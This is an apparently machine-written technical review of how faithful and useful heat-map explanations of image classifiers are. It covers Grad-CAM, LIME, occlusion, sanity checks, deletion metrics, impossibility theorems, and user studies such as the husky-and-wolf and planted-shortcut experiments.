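| Random | 0.075 | – |

The edge map hit the edited region most often, but blurring the places it marked had no clear advantage over blurring random places. Its hits reflect where people tend to request edits and can't be evidence about the detector. The outlines of the edited regions in this study were imperfect, because the editing tools also changed pixels outside the requested region.

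Two maps of the same network can also differ in this way. In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) studied a network that outlines foot ulcers instead of classifying pictures. Grad-CAM had 87% of its heat inside the wound, while attention rollout, which follows the attention weights through a transformer's layers, had only 10% there. Attention rollout was still significantly more faithful in a test on 200 pictures.

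A map may miss the object because the classifier relied on a shortcut. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, cite earlier work on a widely used collection of brain scans, in which a classifier predicted the type of tumour from information outside the tumour, including cues from the anatomy and the choice of slices. A map that marks healthy tissue in these scans could be accurate, and it would be more useful than one that marks the tumour because it would expose the shortcut. But a miss alone doesn't show that a shortcut exists, so someone still has to alter the marked tissue and run the classifier again.

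Finally, a map may mark neither the object nor what the classifier used. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. For a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, Grad-CAM drew nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner whatever the defect. The average rank correlation between the heat and the defects was 0.037. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.486, compared with 0.091 for RISE on the same network, so the network evidently depended on regions that RISE's random masks revealed but Grad-CAM missed. Part of the reason may be that the wafer images were only 64 pixels wide, which leaves very few cells in the last feature maps.

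### Maps that train object detectors

Researchers sometimes use heat maps to train an object detector without hand-drawn boxes. They train a classifier on image labels, draw a box around the hot area of each map, and train the detector on those boxes. A working detector is not enough to show that the maps explain the classifier.

The detector's success shows only that the boxes often contained the objects. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so boxes drawn in the centre of every picture would also contain many objects. Kuturin and colleagues cite research showing that assuming objects are near the centre largely explained the results of methods for locating objects from picture labels. Training also averages over thousands of boxes, so the detector can still learn from them if many are bad, whereas someone who wants an explanation usually wants it for one particular picture.

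Locating an object and explaining its classification can require different maps. If the classifier recognises huskies by their muzzles, a faithful map marks the muzzle, and a bounding box drawn from it is too small for the dog. Spreading the heat over the whole dog would improve the box but make the map less faithful.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. They first replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the same kind of network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the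 pictures.

Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

After the researchers randomised the network's top layers, maps from integrated gradients and from gradients multiplied by the pixel values still showed the outline of a bird, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Someone looking only at absolute values would probably have accepted the maps as explanations of a network whose top layers no longer held anything it had learned.

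A map that is supposed to explain what a network has learned must pass these tests, but passing is not sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. For example, a program that used the weights to choose a random spot on the picture would pass both tests. Grad-CAM also passed, although the experiment with the unseen part of the picture showed that it can put heat on an area that the classifier head does not use.

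*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method fails also depends on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to mark. Its experiments therefore used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. On these pictures, guided backpropagation also passed, and its maps marked the object that determined the label. This weakens the case for rejecting the method everywhere, but the maps that Adebayo and colleagues made still can't show what training changed, because they look the same for a random network.

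### Better localisation in brain scans

Akter and colleagues tested whether a training method that improves localisation also improves faithfulness. The method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, rewards a network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped picture matches the original picture's map after the same flip or crop. Training doesn't use tumour outlines. The researchers compared the method with ordinary training on a ResNet-50, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients and covering three types of tumour. They divided the patients into five groups and tested each group's scans on networks trained without them.

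| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both measures of localisation improved. The outlines were the same for both networks, so a difference in the chance level can't explain the gain. Of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of a general improvement in faithfulness.

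The insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them is 0.37 for both networks. This would happen if consistency training made the network slightly more confident about altered scans in general without changing the quality of its maps. Both changes are also smaller than the standard deviations across the five patient groups, which were 0.06 to 0.07.

The results for each tumour type suggest that the areas under the insertion and deletion curves may also partly reflect a bias in the network. With ordinary training, both areas were high for meningioma (0.96 for insertion and 0.69 for deletion) and low for pituitary tumours (0.43 and 0.07). A network that tends to classify scans with missing parts as meningioma would produce this pattern whatever its maps looked like. Curves for a random map would have shown how much of each area comes from such a bias.

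The study covers one collection, one type of network, one kind of heat map and one random seed. The training aimed to make the maps more consistent, but Akter and colleagues didn't measure numerically whether it had. The results also don't show that either network relied on a shortcut. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, while the pointing-game result stayed below 13%. The networks may have used other tissue, or Grad-CAM may have missed what they used.

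### A mammography audit with controls

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) used controls to separate explanations of this kind. The study tested whether heat maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where the tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer. It used 1,345 views with malignant lesions, three types of convolutional network, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

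The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map was on or within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 44% of dense views and 58% of other views. To correct for chance, Jaheen worked out how often a random point in each breast would fall that close to the lesion. A random point would do so slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

For the share of heat, the correction compares the heat per pixel inside and outside the lesion. If the lesion covers a share $a$ of the breast and receives a share $h$ of the heat, the energy lift is

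$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{h/a}{(1-h)/(1-a)}$$

An even map gets zero, and each additional point, or bit, doubles the ratio. A lesion that covers 2% of the breast and gets 10% of the heat has a lift of about 2.4 bits. One that covers 20% and gets 40% has a lift of only 1.4, although its share of the heat is four times as large. (Jaheen also mixes in a small amount of even heat, so that a lesion with no heat still gets a finite value.)

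Lift was lower in dense breasts with all three methods, but dense breasts also contained more calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks that all the methods located poorly. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases reduced the gap for Grad-CAM from 0.86 bits to 0.15. The gap for occlusion fell from 1.27 bits to 0.56 and remained statistically significant. Most of the remaining gap came from one type of network, and none of the gaps was significant when Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods.

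A further control was a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one to mark small spots that stand out. Its lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are harder to see. All three methods had larger unadjusted gaps, but only the excess for occlusion remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap disappeared in the networks with randomised weights that Jaheen tested, which suggests that it depends partly on what the networks had learned.

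Jaheen also tested directly whether the classifiers relied on the lesion. He filled the lesion with surrounding tissue, recorded the fall in the class score, and subtracted the average fall caused by filling regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The subtraction removes any effect of filling a patch that doesn't depend on its location. By this measure, the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. The fill may have contributed to this result, since dense tissue is white like many lesions, and a patch filled with it may still look suspicious.

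The audit also used ROAD to test faithfulness. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the hottest pixels first lowered the class score more than removing the coldest first. The maps therefore carried information about the classifiers, even though the Grad-CAM peaks missed about half of the lesions. A peak away from the cancer may correctly show that the classifier was using something else. The ROAD test does not show whether a doctor could use such a map to catch a wrong diagnosis.

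The mammograms were digitised films from one collection, and every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found. The results concern distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones and may not apply to screening.

### The circularity of deletion scores

A deletion curve is a series of occlusions, so if it uses the same fill as a sliding-patch map, the test partly repeats the measurements that produced the map. This gives that map an advantage over maps made by other methods.

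Changing the fill can change the winner. Kuturin and colleagues used blur both to make their occlusion maps and to score them, and they name this as a weakness. On an earlier version of their detector, scoring with the average colour instead of blur reversed the sign of the advantage for their methods based on superpixels. Jia and colleagues found a similar effect on wafers when they compared deletion areas with two fills:

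| Network and map | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout was clearly the best method when pixels were replaced with zeros and almost the worst when they were blurred. Zero is the value of the empty background in these pictures, so replacing a defect with zeros removes it completely. Blurring can leave traces of a small defect, which lowers the score of a map that marks the defect precisely.

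One reply to the circularity objection is that faithfulness always refers to a stated intervention. If the question is what happens when blur covers part of the picture, a method that measures this directly should score best, but the result shouldn't be reported as faithfulness in general. The test also doesn't simply repeat the method, because a deletion curve removes many places together, while a sliding patch removes them one at a time. Nor does using the same fill in the method and the test guarantee a good score. On photographs of faulty products, Jia and colleagues scored RISE with the same fill that it uses for its masks, and its deletion area for ResNet-18 was 0.886, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.413.

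To make the test harder to pass by accident, researchers can also score each map with a fill that its method didn't use and require it to beat a random map and a centre map under every fill. These precautions reduce the advantage of a shared fill, but the test still relies on altered pictures.

Faithfulness can also be tested by planting evidence in images instead of deleting parts of them. Li and colleagues describe BAM, a collection of images made by pasting objects from one set of photographs onto scenes from another. One network learns to name the objects in these images, and another learns to name the scenes. A faithful method should put more heat on a pasted dog when it explains the object network than when it explains the scene network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses the same approach with pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label.

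This kind of test depends on the network using only the planted evidence. High accuracy makes that likely only if nothing else in the picture predicts the label, so the test's designers have to combine objects and backgrounds at random. Pasted objects are also compact and have clear borders, so a method that finds a pasted dog could still fail on an ordinary photograph, where the evidence may be spread across the dog's fur, the snow and the shadow between them.

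## What a map of places leaves out of a decision

Suppose a heat map is faithful: covering the places it marks changes the classifier's output, and covering the rest of the picture doesn't. The map then shows which places the classifier relied on, but a person who asks why the classifier chose a label may want more than a place. The argument that a heat map can't provide it has four steps:

1. An account of a decision names the properties that mattered and how they combined, in enough detail to predict the answer for changed pictures.
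2. A heat map gives one number for each place.
3. Classifiers that use different properties, or combine the same properties differently, can have the same heat map.
4. A heat map therefore doesn't settle which account is right.

The first step sets a standard for explanations that some philosophers think is too high. The second only describes what a heat map is, and the third needs examples.

### One patch and many rules

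A heat map of a ladybird photograph might mark the wing cases, which are red, spotted and round. Three classifiers could each give "ladybird" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, one depending on the colour, one on the spots and one on the outline.

| Change to the wing cases | Colour classifier | Spots classifier | Outline classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Covered with a grey square | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
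| Painted yellow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spots painted over in red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Outline made square | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Occlusion uses only the first two rows, so the wing cases get an importance of 0.8 for all three classifiers. LIME also shows or hides the whole region. All three maps are faithful and identical.

Combinations of properties add many more possibilities. Three properties that can each be present or absent give eight versions of the wing cases, and a rule labels each version "ladybird" or "not a ladybird". The map fixes only two of these labels, for the original (all three properties) and for the grey square (none of them). Each of the other six can be either label, so $2^6 = 64$ rules share the map. They include "red and spotted", "red or round", and "red, unless it is spotted but not round". The same problem arose with places instead of properties when LIME gave equal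 coefficients for "either region" and "both regions".

Grad-CAM loses the property at a different point, when it adds up the weighted feature maps. The network keeps different patterns in separate feature maps, and the sum combines them. If a "red" feature map contributes 5 to a cell and a "spots" feature map contributes 3, the cell gets 8. It would also get 8 if "red" contributed 0 and "spots" contributed 8.

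### The husky and the flute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known example of maps that look essentially the same for two different answers. The paper shows one photograph of a Siberian husky with two attention maps, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Rudin concludes that knowing which part of a picture a network uses doesn't tell the user what the network does with that part. She also criticises showing a map only for the correct label, since the maps for the wrong labels might look just as convincing.

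The figure has more than one possible explanation. The maps may be unfaithful, since Rudin herself says that such maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same for every class. Both maps may also be faithful but look alike because software rescales the colours. Covering the dog might, for example, lower the husky score by 8 points and the flute score by only 0.08. Or the dog might add a lot to both scores. Raw values or a contrastive map would help in the last two cases, but neither would distinguish the three ladybird classifiers. The husky and flute example is a good warning about reading a single map, but the ladybird example better supports the claim that faithful maps don't show which property the classifier used.

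A closer example from Rudin is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Because both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race, although the original never uses it. Properties inside a single patch of a photograph are often correlated too. If nearly every red wing case in a collection of ladybirds also has spots, even thousands of ordinary photographs would hardly distinguish the classifier that uses colour from the one that uses spots.

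Rudin proposes that people stop calling such approximations explanations and call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those terms suit LIME well because its coefficients are average effects. She prefers models built so that people can follow how they reach a prediction. She argues that some interpretability can be built into image classifiers this way without losing accuracy, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

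### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a more general limit on methods that give each input a number. They make two assumptions about the method and one about the models:

- The method is complete: the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline.
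- The method is linear: the numbers for a sum of two models are the sums of the numbers for each model.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model can behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

If $\phi_j(f,x)$ is the number for input $j$ and $X'$ is drawn from the baseline, completeness means

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

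The theorems concern using these numbers to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether its score would rise if one input increased a little. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance when the truth is no. A person who ignores the numbers and guesses yes 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no way of reading the numbers gets a total above 1.

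A picture with a single pixel shows how that can happen. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black. One model's score is five times the brightness, so it rises from 0 to 4. A second model's score rises from 0 to 6 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls to 4 at 0.8. Completeness requires the pixel's number to be 4 for both models, but making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

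The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, and it applies to several practical tasks, including finding features that a model wrongly relies on and finding a change to the input that would reverse a decision. This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist within the class, but not how often trained classifiers resemble them. The result also depends on the question being asked: an ordinary gradient is not complete, but it perfectly distinguishes the two models in the one-pixel example, whose slopes are 5 and −10.

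The theorems don't cover LIME, because it isn't complete. For example, if any one of three regions is enough for an output of 1 and the samples are weighted equally, each region gets a coefficient of 0.25. The coefficients add up to 0.75, but hiding all three regions lowers the output by 1. Single-region occlusion isn't complete either, as the two toy rules showed.

The theorems also don't cover Grad-CAM as people normally use it. Even with an averaging head, the map isn't complete, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and so changes the sum. That sum is also over activations in the last convolutional layer rather than pixels, and an averaging head is too simple to provide the rich class of models that the theorems require.

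A method that the theorems don't cover can still be uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested a version of LIME that treats every pixel as a separate feature, and it did little better than random guessing on images. Most people use LIME with superpixels, so the result may not carry over to ordinary LIME maps. The limit shown by the ladybird example is more relevant to the three methods in this report, because it doesn't depend on completeness or linearity.

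*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own number fails even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The bicycle that a classifier recognises only by both wheels illustrates the difficulty. If the output is 1 with both wheels visible and 0 otherwise, an exact additive map would need $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ for the separate wheels but $a + b = 1$ for the pair.

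Giving the pair its own number solves this problem. The two-wheel rule gets 0 for each wheel and 1 for the pair, while a rule that needs only one wheel gets 1 for each wheel and −1 for the pair. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features. But scoring every group quickly becomes impractical, since 60 superpixels have 1,770 pairs alone. Even a perfect list of groups shows only which places affect the classifier's output together, not what the classifier detected there.

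### Idealised explanations

It may be too strict to demand an account that predicts how the classifier would answer when a picture is changed. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods like LIME against the objection that they offer rationalisations instead of explanations. Critics argue that a surrogate probably can't provide much understanding, because it computes a different function from the classifier and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts about surrogates but denies that the conclusion follows.

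Fleisher mainly compares LIME to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they never interacted. No real gas is like that, but a student who learns the law understands gases better than before. On his account, people understand why something happened if they grasp and can use information about the causal patterns behind it, and this understanding comes in degrees. He argues that LIME simplifies the classifier, sets the influence of unimportant features to zero so that users can ignore them, and directs attention to one pattern, much as useful scientific models do.

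One of his examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. A developer who learns this from a LIME map can predict that the classifier will fail on a wolf standing on grass, without needing to know whether it detected the whiteness of the snow or its texture. Such a map therefore explains some of the classifier's behavior.

The reply works less well for pictures than for other data. Fleisher mentions "cat shaped ears" and an applicant's debt-to-income ratio as features that LIME might identify. LIME can change the ratio itself, so it marks a property of the applicant, but in a picture it can only hide the patch that contains the ears. The map would be the same if the classifier had responded to the colour of the fur there, and the words "cat shaped" come from the person looking at the map.

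The success of an idealisation also depends on what it distorts. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computation, but it led to too much of the pollution being attributed to farms and too little to roads, and the model's developers later removed it. Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation under which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She finds that the leading feature-importance methods often fail this standard.

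LIME's linear surrogate leaves out interactions between regions of a picture. This omission matters when the classifier's output depends on two regions together, but not when each region contributes independently. The ideal gas law can similarly leave out the forces between molecules at low pressure, where they make little difference.

Fleisher sets a stricter standard for explanations owed to the people a decision affects. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of their low income, income must actually have driven the decision. By that standard, a hospital with a faithful map could tell a patient that the classifier relied on a shadow in the left lung, but not that it relied on the shadow's ragged edge.

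### Tests that change one property

Testing the classifier on altered images can identify its rule when a map can't. In the ladybird example, painting the wing cases yellow and running the classifier again rules out half of the 64 rules. Each further version halves the number again, and after all six only one rule is left. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can be a better way to find out than many elaborate attribution methods.

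The map still saves work. With 60 superpixels and three properties for each, there are 180 single changes to test, but only three if a faithful map marks one superpixel. The most useful way to combine the two methods is probably to choose the region from the map, then change its properties one at a time to see which ones matter.

Changing one property at a time is harder than covering a region. Painting over the spots also makes the wing cases brighter on average and removes small edges. A badly painted yellow ladybird may change the classifier's answer just because it looks strange, which is the off-distribution objection again. The tester also has to think of the right property to change. With ten properties instead of three, there would be 1,022 untested versions of the wing cases. Few people need to test them all, though. Someone who only wants to know whether the classifier will work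 on yellow ladybirds can test it on pictures of them.

Knowing a classifier's complete rule doesn't tell us whether the rule is a good one. Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world. Suppose a classifier subtracts the brightness of a wall from the brightness of a dog's fur. The subtraction might correct for the lighting, which would help with new photographs. Or most of the huskies in the training pictures might have stood in front of dark walls, which would make the wall a shortcut. The formula and the heat map would be the same in both cases, so we would have to examine the data to tell which it was.

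### Maps of separate concepts

Concept-based methods look for the property inside the network instead of changing the picture. They use information that Grad-CAM loses when it adds the feature maps together.

Concept relevance propagation passes a class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. At a chosen layer, it lets the score through only one filter or small set of filters at a time, which produces a separate heat map for each. In the earlier example, the "red" filter's contribution of 5 and the "spots" filter's contribution of 3 would appear on two maps instead of as a single 8. The method also collects pictures for which the same filter contributed strongly to the output, so a person can work out what the filter detects.

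CRAFT doesn't assume that a single filter corresponds to a single property. It cuts many pictures that the network assigns to one class into crops and records the network's activations for each crop in a table $A$. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a recurring pattern of activations, called a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept every crop contains. Varying these amounts shows how strongly each concept affects the class score. CRAFT can then draw a heat map for each concept and display the crops that contain the most of it. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can repeat the search in an earlier layer to split it up.

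Both methods add evidence about what the network detected, but a person still has to name it from examples. If every example is both red and spotted, the viewer can't tell which of the two the concept stands for. Painting the wing cases yellow would be a fair check here too, because the activation of the "red" concept should fall if it stands for red. People can also miss the common element altogether, as Zeiler and Fergus's grass example showed. Even a list that gives the importance of each concept can leave unclear whether the classifier needed all of them or whether any one would have been enough.

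### When places are enough

Many practical questions don't require a full account of the decision. The developer of the wolf and husky classifier, for example, wants to know whether it uses the snow or the animal. These are in different parts of the image, so a heat map can help to decide between the two hypotheses.

How much the map helps depends on how faithful it is. Suppose the developer thinks the classifier is equally likely to be using the snow or the animal. One method marks the snow in 90% of pictures when the classifier uses the snow, and in 10% when it uses the animal. If this method marks the snow in a picture, the probability that the classifier uses the snow rises from 50% to 90%. With a less faithful method, whose figures are 60% and 40%, it rises only to 60%. More maps from the same method may not help much, because they can share the same error.

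Suppose a developer thinks the classifier is equally likely to be using the whiteness of the snow or its texture. Even a perfectly faithful map would mark the snow equally often in both cases, so the probability of each stays at 50% however many maps the developer makes.

The map must also make the comparison that the developer is asking about. An animal's fur and ears, like the bodies of the two gulls, may add as much to the score for "husky" as to the score for "wolf", so that the snow determines which score is higher. A faithful map of the "wolf" score might still mark the fur and ears, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't depend on snow. A faithful map of the difference between the two scores would mark the snow.

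## What people and error checks can infer from heat maps

A heat map is useful if a person or an automatic check does better at some task with the map than without it. Neither localisation nor faithfulness guarantees this. A map could mark exactly the places that the classifier relied on without helping the viewer predict the classifier's mistakes. Usefulness also depends on the task, and most of the favourable evidence concerns judging whether a classifier will work on new pictures, rather than whether its answer for one patient is right.

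### The husky and wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were correct. The classifier mislabelled a husky on snow as "wolf" and a wolf without snow as "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

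| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same ten photographs a second time. The second look probably doesn't explain all of the change, since at least 13 students mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations.

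This case suits heat maps unusually well, because the snow and the animal are in different places and anyone can recognise snow once it is marked. Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow, so for them the explanations confirmed a guess.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of text classifiers. They asked people recruited online to compare two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was more accurate on ordinary test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but relied on clues such as author names, and it did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants who saw explanations were good at picking the classifier that worked better on the new pages. Text may be an easier case than pictures, though, because a highlighted word is itself the evidence.

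### Choosing the better network

The Grad-CAM paper describes two studies with online workers, using the finer-grained Guided Grad-CAM maps. In one, 43 workers saw a map for one of the two objects in a picture and had to say which object it was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the Guided Grad-CAM maps carried some information about the class, but workers still misread nearly four in ten.

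In the other study, 54 workers judged which network seemed more reliable, VGG-16 or the less accurate AlexNet. The researchers used only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, so the labels alone gave no reason to prefer either. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, the average rating was 1.27 when workers saw Guided Grad-CAM maps and 1.00 when they saw guided backpropagation maps.

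The workers preferred the better network, but the study compared only one pair of networks. They may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked tidier, in which case they could also have preferred a worse network with tidy maps. The result for guided backpropagation makes this explanation more plausible, because that method's maps hardly depend on what a network has learned.

The same researchers also gave a more practical example, without participants. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each, but it reached only 82% accuracy on new pictures. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which led the researchers to suspect that the model was relying on gender. They found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy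 rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. Both the count and the retraining supported their suspicion. Like the snow, this shortcut was easy to locate on a map, because faces and uniforms are in different parts of the picture.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

People can gain or lose trust for poor reasons, so Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether maps helped people predict a classifier's answers (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021). They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks.

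In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Maps appeared only while participants studied, so nobody could read an answer off a map during the test. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching places without using the classifier.

One task again used huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier. Another used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. In both animal tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help. The score for a type of map is the participants' accuracy with it divided by their accuracy without maps, averaged over the rounds.

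| Maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching places (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On pictures of huskies and wolves, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers in the last round, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. Participants also did significantly better with occlusion maps and with SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The control maps didn't help, so the benefit can't come merely from having something extra to look at. The original husky study had no such control group.

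None of the methods helped on the foxes. On the leaves, the gains were significant for pixel gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not for Grad-CAM or occlusion, whose maps may be too coarse to show fine details such as veins and leaf edges.

Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of the result for the foxes was how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape the classifier associates with which fox. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the result. Deletion scores didn't predict which maps helped people, and there was even a hint that more faithful maps helped less.

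This explanation fits the argument that heat maps show places but leave out properties. However, it rests on only three tasks, and the fox task was hard in other ways. The researchers chose that pair because the classifier got it wrong so often, and the classifier's mistakes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures.

### Shortcuts that the viewer does not suspect

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on snow can check whether the map marks it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which nobody suspects a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class.

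To check that the classifiers had learned the shortcut, they then added the tag to untagged pictures that a classifier had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the answer changed to the tag's class. They considered a classifier reliant on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

The maps came from pixel gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the results may not hold for occlusion, LIME or Grad-CAM. The maps usually marked a tag when the picture contained one and the classifier used it. They were much less reliable for the blur. A map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, so a developer who looks only at untagged X-rays may never find the problem.

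The maps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. For dog photographs with a tag, pixel-gradient maps scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so heat on the tag was not good evidence that the classifier relied on it. The measure compares whole images, so large blank areas may have raised both scores.

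In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. TCAV, one of the methods tested, measures how much a classifier's answer depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. The table gives median ratings.

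| Classifier and participants | No explanation | SmoothGrad | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, not warned | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Normal, warned | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortcut, not warned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Shortcut, warned | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned participants never clearly rejected the shortcut classifier, and that warned participants did so only with TCAV. SmoothGrad did lower the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so these participants became less sure about the classifier but did not reject it.

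Ribeiro and colleagues didn't tell the students in the husky study about the snow either, but it was plainly visible in the photographs, and 12 students guessed it without help. A slight blur in the background is much harder to notice or name. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some kinds of explanation can reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare them on this task.

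### Trust, ability and mathematical scores

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. They asked people how much they trusted and liked the maps, tested what people could do with them, and computed seven mathematical measures. The analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one type of map.

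In each of 12 trials, participants saw three pictures from one ImageNet class with their heat maps. They estimated what percentage of pictures from that class a ResNet-50 labels correctly. They also predicted which of six other pictures it would label correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated percentage | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
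| Wrong predictions for further pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Measures on which it scored best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

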